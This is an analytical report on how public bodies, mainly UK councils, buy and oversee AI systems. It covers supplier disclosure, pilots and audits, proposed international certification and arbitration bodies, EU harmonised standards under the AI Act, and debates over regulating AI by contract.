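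### How much a supplier should reveal

Vogl calls for open model specifications, and Neudert and Howard want even proprietary algorithms to be explainable. Ramizo, by contrast, doubts the value of seeing the algorithms and would have suppliers justify their data collection instead. Neudert and Howard suggest tiers of explanation, so that anyone who operates a tool understands its basic functions and government technologists understand it in more depth. Suppliers would also have to disclose updates, major bug fixes and security breaches.

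Some of this disagreement comes from the word "algorithm", because disclosing one could mean revealing the source code, a description of the model and its training data, or the reasons for a particular result. Ramizo's doubt is most convincing for source code, which may contain trade secrets and which many buyers could not interpret. It is much weaker for the other two. A family that loses a benefit needs to know why, and a supplier's justification for collecting data won't explain the decision. Ramizo's source was Singapore's technology agency. It runs five specialist centres for AI and data, so it can probably test a product well without seeing the code, but few councils could.

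Where a system affects people's rights, the World Economic Forum sensibly wants the supplier to document the training data, the variables that contributed most to a result and the checks the model went through. It considers the exact inner workings less important. Its example is Google's model cards, short documents on a model's performance and limitations. If a supplier has good reason to protect a trade secret, the buyer can explore partial disclosure or a limited review. Simpler models are easier to explain but may predict less accurately than neural networks. Vogl notes that greater transparency may sometimes lead a council to choose a traditional method over AI.

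In the eighth of its ten main points, the UK Government adds a commercial argument against black-box systems, which is that they can lock the buyer in to one supplier. If other suppliers can interpret a system's outputs, the buyer is more likely to find one that can continue or extend it. In the tender, the buyer should therefore ask how the supplier selects variables, which techniques the model uses, where the training data came from and what the model's limits are.

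This argument is only partly right. A rival may understand a system and still lack the licence to modify it or the data to rebuild it, and a council that has kept its data can replace an opaque system without understanding it. Explainability helps most when a new supplier takes over the old model, while data and licences matter more when the council replaces the model altogether. The better reason to insist on explanations is that the council has to answer for the decisions. The UK Government makes the department liable for a system's use, and suggests that the supplier may need to take responsibility for technical quality and security. A dispute over that division would be hard to settle if nobody outside the company could examine the system.

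### Subscriptions and AI inside other software

Most of these remedies assume that the buyer can write the contract. The Open Contracting Partnership spoke to more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere for a 2025 article, and found that public bodies were mainly buying off-the-shelf licences for products such as writing assistants, data analysis and document tools. These were often available through cloud or office software they already used. Central agencies increasingly negotiated these deals for whole governments. Public bodies also acquired AI without buying it, through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships or new features in existing tools.

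Interviews cannot show what share of the market each route accounts for. The organisation's 2026 article puts UK public contracts for AI in 2025 at 521, worth £1.17 billion in total, or about £2.2 million each on average. The total value was twice the previous year's. It may well leave out AI features that came with broader software deals.

According to the Open Contracting Partnership, a buyer taking out a subscription mostly compares the supplier's standard terms with its own requirements and looks for gaps. It has a real chance to write those requirements into the contract only when the system is customised or newly built. The Partnership's *Ways to buy AI* associates off-the-shelf products with limited technical staff, and the other two routes with strong technical staff. Buyers with limited technical staff, who most need protective clauses, are therefore the least likely to negotiate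 them.

This makes Singapore's bulk approach more attractive for general-purpose models than for specialised systems. A central agency may win terms on data use and export that no single council could get. But fewer people make the decisions, and the Open Contracting Partnership's *Insights on AI adoption* warns that central licences leave procurement staff with a limited role. An AI assistant that comes with an office suite may also create a different form of lock-in, because a council that wants to change assistants may have to move its email and documents as well, or pay for two products.

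The UK government's response relies mainly on disclosure. Procurement Policy Note 017, updated in February 2025, applies to central government departments and their agencies, and other public bodies may choose to follow it. Suppliers may use AI to write bids, and two of the note's three sample questions are about whether they have done so. The third is about whether the product or service itself uses AI. The note gives the example of a video-conferencing system that can transcribe or translate meetings. When buying such a system, the department should make sure that the contract forbids the supplier from training models on the recordings without written consent.

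Buyers are not allowed to score the answers to the sample questions, though they can add their own scored questions if the tender documents explain how they will be scored. This makes the sample questions easy to adopt, but weak. Under the Procurement Act, a buyer can exclude a supplier for giving misleading information only if the supplier gained an unfair advantage in the award. That would be hard to prove when the answer earned no marks.

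The buyer also can't use a question in the tender to learn about a feature that the supplier adds two years later. The contract needs a clause that requires the supplier to give notice of new AI features and lets the buyer switch them off. Neudert and Howard's proposed duty to disclose system updates would cover the notice, but not the right to switch features off.

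## Checking the system after purchase, and who sets the standards

After the contract is signed, someone has to check whether the supplier's system works, both before it goes live and for as long as it runs. The commission's working papers leave most of these checks to the buyer. Its final report adds outside institutions that could share the work.

### Pilots, milestones and the old system

The check Ramizo stresses most is a pilot, in which the agency tries the system on a small scale and approves the full project only if the results are satisfactory. The agency then divides the project into milestones, checks the quality of what the supplier delivers at each one, and reports problems promptly. Once the system is running, the agency should do another assessment to see whether it achieves its purpose.

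Ramizo suggests that the government and the supplier share the cost of the pilot. This would help an agency with little money, but a supplier that has paid for half the pilot will expect the main contract, and officials may find it awkward to refuse. A written pass mark, agreed by both sides beforehand, would make refusing easier. Ramizo wants the targets to describe improvements in residents' lives or in the agency's work, since a system can score well on technical measures without solving the problem. Officials should also check for discriminatory results and find out how the product performed for earlier customers.

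The agency should keep its old system until the new one has proved reliable. If it removes the old one too early and the AI fails, residents lose the service. An official at the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation told Ramizo that it is "risky to replace an existing system", so the corporation runs long pilots and introduces new technology piece by piece. Ramizo considers this most important for reformer and aspirant projects, where a failure would damage a core service.

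The old system also gives the buyer something to compare the new one with. Suppose a council pilots software for finding unlicensed shared houses. Inspectors visit the 50 addresses it ranks highest and find 20 that need a licence. They then visit 50 addresses chosen the old way, from residents' tips and local knowledge, and find 25. On its own, the first figure might have looked good enough for the council to approve software that made its inspections worse.

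Running two systems at once costs more, and Ramizo does not say how an agency with few resources should pay for it. He wants planners to decide in advance when and how they would abandon the new system, which is easier to do while the old one still works.

### Monitoring, logs and audits

A model that passes its pilot can become less accurate later, for instance if rents rise and landlords start dividing up different kinds of houses. The UK Government asks for "lifespan testing, not a one-time decision" in the last of the ten main points of its guidelines. The buyer should agree with the supplier how to monitor the model in use. The guidelines also recommend fixed dates for reassessment, logs that cover every phase from modelling and training to use, and an easy way for staff to report suspected unauthorised behaviour.

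Neudert and Howard also propose activity logs, external audits and a duty on suppliers to keep their systems auditable. An audit is an examination of a system, its data and its records against stated requirements. The UK guidelines treat independent audits as something a buyer "can also consider". Neudert and Howard's proposed duty to disclose updates would also help with testing, because a council that doesn't know a model has changed has no particular reason to test it again.

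Neither text explains what should happen when a system already in use fails a test. In Ramizo's scheme, a project does not go ahead if its pilot fails. For later failures, the buyer needs a contract that lets it suspend the system or withhold payment.

Monitoring can also miss errors when the system's output determines what gets checked. If inspectors visit only the addresses that the software recommends, they will never learn which problem houses it missed. A council could also send them to a few random addresses, although managers under pressure to save money may resent visits that mostly find nothing.

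### An international panel and a tribunal

An auditor needs requirements to check a system against, and few councils could write them alone. In its first recommendation, the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance proposes two new international bodies, one for scientific advice and one for disputes.

The commissioners model the scientific body on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published climate research for governments. The new body would coordinate research on AI in public services, arrange peer review of work on auditing methods, and identify points of consensus, including which procurement processes are effective. It would also supply evidence for standards, certificates and toolkits. A council considering a model to predict risks to children could then consult an impartial summary of how such models had performed, instead of relying on the supplier's case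 studies.

Speed is the main difficulty. The climate panel takes years to complete each full assessment, and an AI product may change several times in that period. A slow body could still be useful on lasting questions, such as whether predictions about individual families are reliable enough to act on, but it would be less useful for assessing a newly released chatbot.

The second body would offer arbitration, in which the parties agree to accept a private tribunal's decision. The commissioners expect disputes over intellectual property, the scope of a supplier's mandate and the consequences of using AI. A buyer whose supplier withheld data at the end of a contract could take the case to specialists, and might get a decision sooner than from a court with little technical knowledge. The commissioners cite the Court of Arbitration for Sport as a model of speed and expertise.

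Both sides would have to opt in, by contract or declaration, and give up appeals to other bodies. Governments would also have to waive sovereign immunity, which protects states from lawsuits. A buyer could get a supplier's consent fairly easily by making it a condition of the tender, but states may be harder to persuade. The commissioners point out that the 1958 New York Convention, which had 168 parties, makes arbitral decisions enforceable. But countries can limit the convention to commercial disputes, so it might not cover a dispute about a public agency's legal duties.

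The tribunal would probably help residents less than buyers. The commissioners say it should resolve disputes involving the "subjects" of AI systems, but they describe only public and private sector organisations opting in. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit has no contract with the supplier that could include an agreement to arbitrate. The commissioners would let outside groups submit information to the tribunal, but this is a much weaker right than bringing a case.

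The commissioners say the tribunal should sit in a stable, neutral jurisdiction and be funded by both governments and industry, with safeguards against their influence. They do not name a location or estimate a cost for either body. As a first step, they propose a feasibility study to settle the costs, location and leadership.

### Certificates and public lists

The final report also recommends a global certification scheme, in which an authorised body would certify that AI systems meet published standards for safety and quality. The certifier would keep checking systems after approval and maintain a public record of government uses of AI that it had judged insufficient. That record may be the most valuable part of the scheme for buyers, because suppliers advertise their successes and nobody has much reason to publicise failures.

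The commissioners cite financial trading software and video gambling machines as products that already undergo audit and certification. The comparison has limits because a gambling machine should work the same way in any town. The first housing model in London failed because it did not suit one borough's records and houses. A general certificate would not have revealed this mismatch, so a council would still need its own pilot.

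The report formally recommends that a "multisector agency" certify systems. But elsewhere the commissioners suggest that the scientific body could design the scheme and that an international standards agency or an industry-based agency might eventually run it. The choice affects how far a buyer could trust the certificate, because an agency that depends on suppliers for income has a reason to be lenient.

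Public lists would be cheaper and quicker to set up. The commissioners want governments to disclose where they use AI, or plan to, through notes on their websites, central databases, and lists of AI suppliers and government-built systems. They suggest the scientific body could combine these into an international database. A buyer could use such a list to find and phone earlier customers.

Vogl proposes something similar for UK councils, a platform with all relevant information about their IT projects, whether they involve suppliers, in-house teams or outside partners. Because it would include all IT, it could also reveal AI in products that weren't sold as AI. Councils could use it to share knowledge and bargaining power, and residents could scrutinise what their council buys. Vogl believes the Local Government Transparency Code of 2015 already allows councils to share information about their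 contracts. He doesn't say who should run the platform or who should make councils keep it up to date.

### How a harmonised standard works

The European Union has gone further than the commission's outline by writing technical standards into law. *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* (McFadden, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a working paper for the commission, examined the first draft of the EU's AI Act. Under the draft, suppliers of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess eligibility for social benefits, would have to manage risks, use good data, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

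A harmonised standard turns such duties into technical requirements. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks one of three recognised standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write the standard. It compares the finished text with its request and, if satisfied, lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a supplier who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity. The standard remains voluntary, but a supplier who doesn't follow it must show compliance another way.

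This could save a public buyer a lot of work. A city buying software to assess benefit claims could ask for evidence that the supplier follows the relevant standards, and spend its own time on local testing. It should also ask who did the checking because, as McFadden and colleagues explain, a supplier that follows a standard can in some cases assess itself instead of using an outside assessor. The presumption also doesn't guarantee safety. Under the draft, a national authority could order a supplier to change or withdraw a system that complied with the law but still put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

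McFadden and colleagues doubted that the standards organisations were ready for this role. Engineers from industry do most of the drafting and tend to favour their employers' interests, while experts on fundamental rights are largely absent. No human rights group was among the 138 respondents to a European Commission consultation on standards in 2021. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, note that the EU had never before used such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Agreeing on when a benefits system is fair is much harder than agreeing on a temperature limit for a kettle.

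The other worry was how long standards take to write. The main European and international organisations had published only nine AI standards between them in 2019 and 2020, and a new one usually takes about three years. The draft let the European Commission write its own "common specifications" where standards were missing or inadequate. McFadden and colleagues saw this as a useful fallback, but feared that it could bypass the expertise and consultation behind ordinary standards.

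### Where the EU's standards stand in late 2026

The warning about time proved right. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the recitals, the European Union (2026) gives the delay in preparing standards as one reason for the postponement, along with slow preparations by national governments.

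By December 2026, one standard had completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it took legal effect on 14 October, after the European Commission listed it in the Official Journal. The standard covers suppliers' quality management, meaning how they organise their work, so meeting it can't show a council that a model performs well on local records.

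The standards closer to a buyer's own concerns are further behind. CEN-CENELEC released *AI Risk Management* (2026) as a draft for comment in May. Its draft on keeping logs, *prEN 18229-1*, is forecast to be published on 30 May 2027, six months before the first high-risk duties apply. The European Commission must still review the text before the standard creates any presumption of conformity.

The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they said they could skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation went well, and deal with any comments in the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. McFadden and colleagues had warned that haste would probably lower the quality of standards, and it could also give rights groups less chance to influence the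 first version. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the drafting process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The EU AI Act does not govern a UK council's purchases as such. But a supplier that also sells high-risk systems in the EU will have to comply with the Act there, and a council can ask for the documents the supplier prepares to do so.

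### Whether buyers should regulate AI

The UK has no equivalent law, so public buyers have to set many of the requirements themselves. Sanchez-Graells calls this approach "AI regulation by contract" and argues against it in *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, a University of Bristol policy briefing that responds to the government's 2023 white paper on AI.

His first objection is that public buyers lack digital skills, and that hiring consultants to fill the gap creates further risks. His second is that agencies have a conflict of interest. An agency that wants an AI system to cut its costs also has to decide how much protection the public needs from that system. The conflict is worse when the government also expects the agency to promote the national AI industry.

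Officials struggle to write exact requirements for complex technology, and procurement law limits how far they can prescribe a technical solution. There are also no generally accepted ways to measure qualities such as explainability. If buyers adopt standards written by industry instead, Sanchez-Graells argues, the government has in effect privatised regulation. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, he calls the UK's approach a "regulatory hallucination", after the plausible but false statements that AI systems sometimes produce.

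He proposes an independent "AI in the public sector Authority". It would check and certify industry standards before buyers could use them, and write its own where no suitable standard existed. Public bodies would need its permission before deploying AI. It would also draw up a plan to attract digital specialists to the public sector.

Supporters of using public purchasing to shape AI standards think governments would lose a useful tool without it. The UK Government says in its guidelines that public spending can create a fair, competitive market and lead to better AI, and it wants tender documents to help spread common norms. Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, describe how local governments in California are starting to use purchasing strategically. A city can start with its next contract, while a new authority may need legislation,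 a budget and many of the same scarce experts. Requiring permission for every system could also delay a harmless chatbot for months.

The conflict of interest is Sanchez-Graells's strongest argument because training does not remove it. Even a highly skilled team may want its own project to go ahead. But an authority in London cannot know every borough's houses or records, so it could not replace local tests. It would be sensible for the authority to set minimum standards and approve high-risk systems, and for buyers to test locally and demand more than the minimum if they wish.

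The commission's proposals come fairly close to this division. The final report proposes that public agencies lead on design, procurement and implementation, while third parties handle accountability and certification under public guidelines. That supports Sanchez-Graells on who should judge whether a system is good enough. However, it stops short of the authority he proposes, because nobody could block an uncertified system. The commissioners would also accept an industry-based certifier, which he would presumably see as another form of privatisation.

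The working papers are more favorable to using government purchasing power to influence industry. Neudert and Howard ask how procurement could help industry build systems designed for good governance. Ramizo lists new local industries among the possible benefits of government AI projects, which comes close to the industrial policy that Sanchez-Graells wants to keep out of procurement.

### What governments and the UN have set up since

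The UK's nearest equivalent to the commission's public lists is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies fill in to describe their algorithmic tools. The government published the first version in November 2021, a month before the commission's final report, and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. The template has questions about outside suppliers, so a buyer can search the published records for a supplier's other customers. Publishing records is optional for councils, so Vogl's proposal for a complete list of their projects remains unfulfilled. Public bodies also write their own entries, so the records cannot replace an independent list of systems found insufficient.

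The UN now also has a scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members summarise existing research in annual reports, which should go out of date less quickly than a climate-style assessment. But the panel covers AI in general and has no special responsibility for public services or procurement. The commissioners had suggested the UN's Summit of the Future as a place to discuss international cooperation, and governments agreed to create the panel at that summit in September 2024. Others had also called for a climate-style panel on AI by then, so the outcome is not evidence of the commission's influence.

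The arbitral body and the global certification scheme seem to have no counterpart so far.

In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells summarises a May 2025 report by a group of UN experts on business and human rights. The experts explained how organisations that buy AI rather than develop it, including states and private companies, could follow the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. They also found that states were increasingly moving beyond voluntary guidance. Their recommendations are not binding, so a council that wanted to hold a supplier to them would have to write them into its contract.
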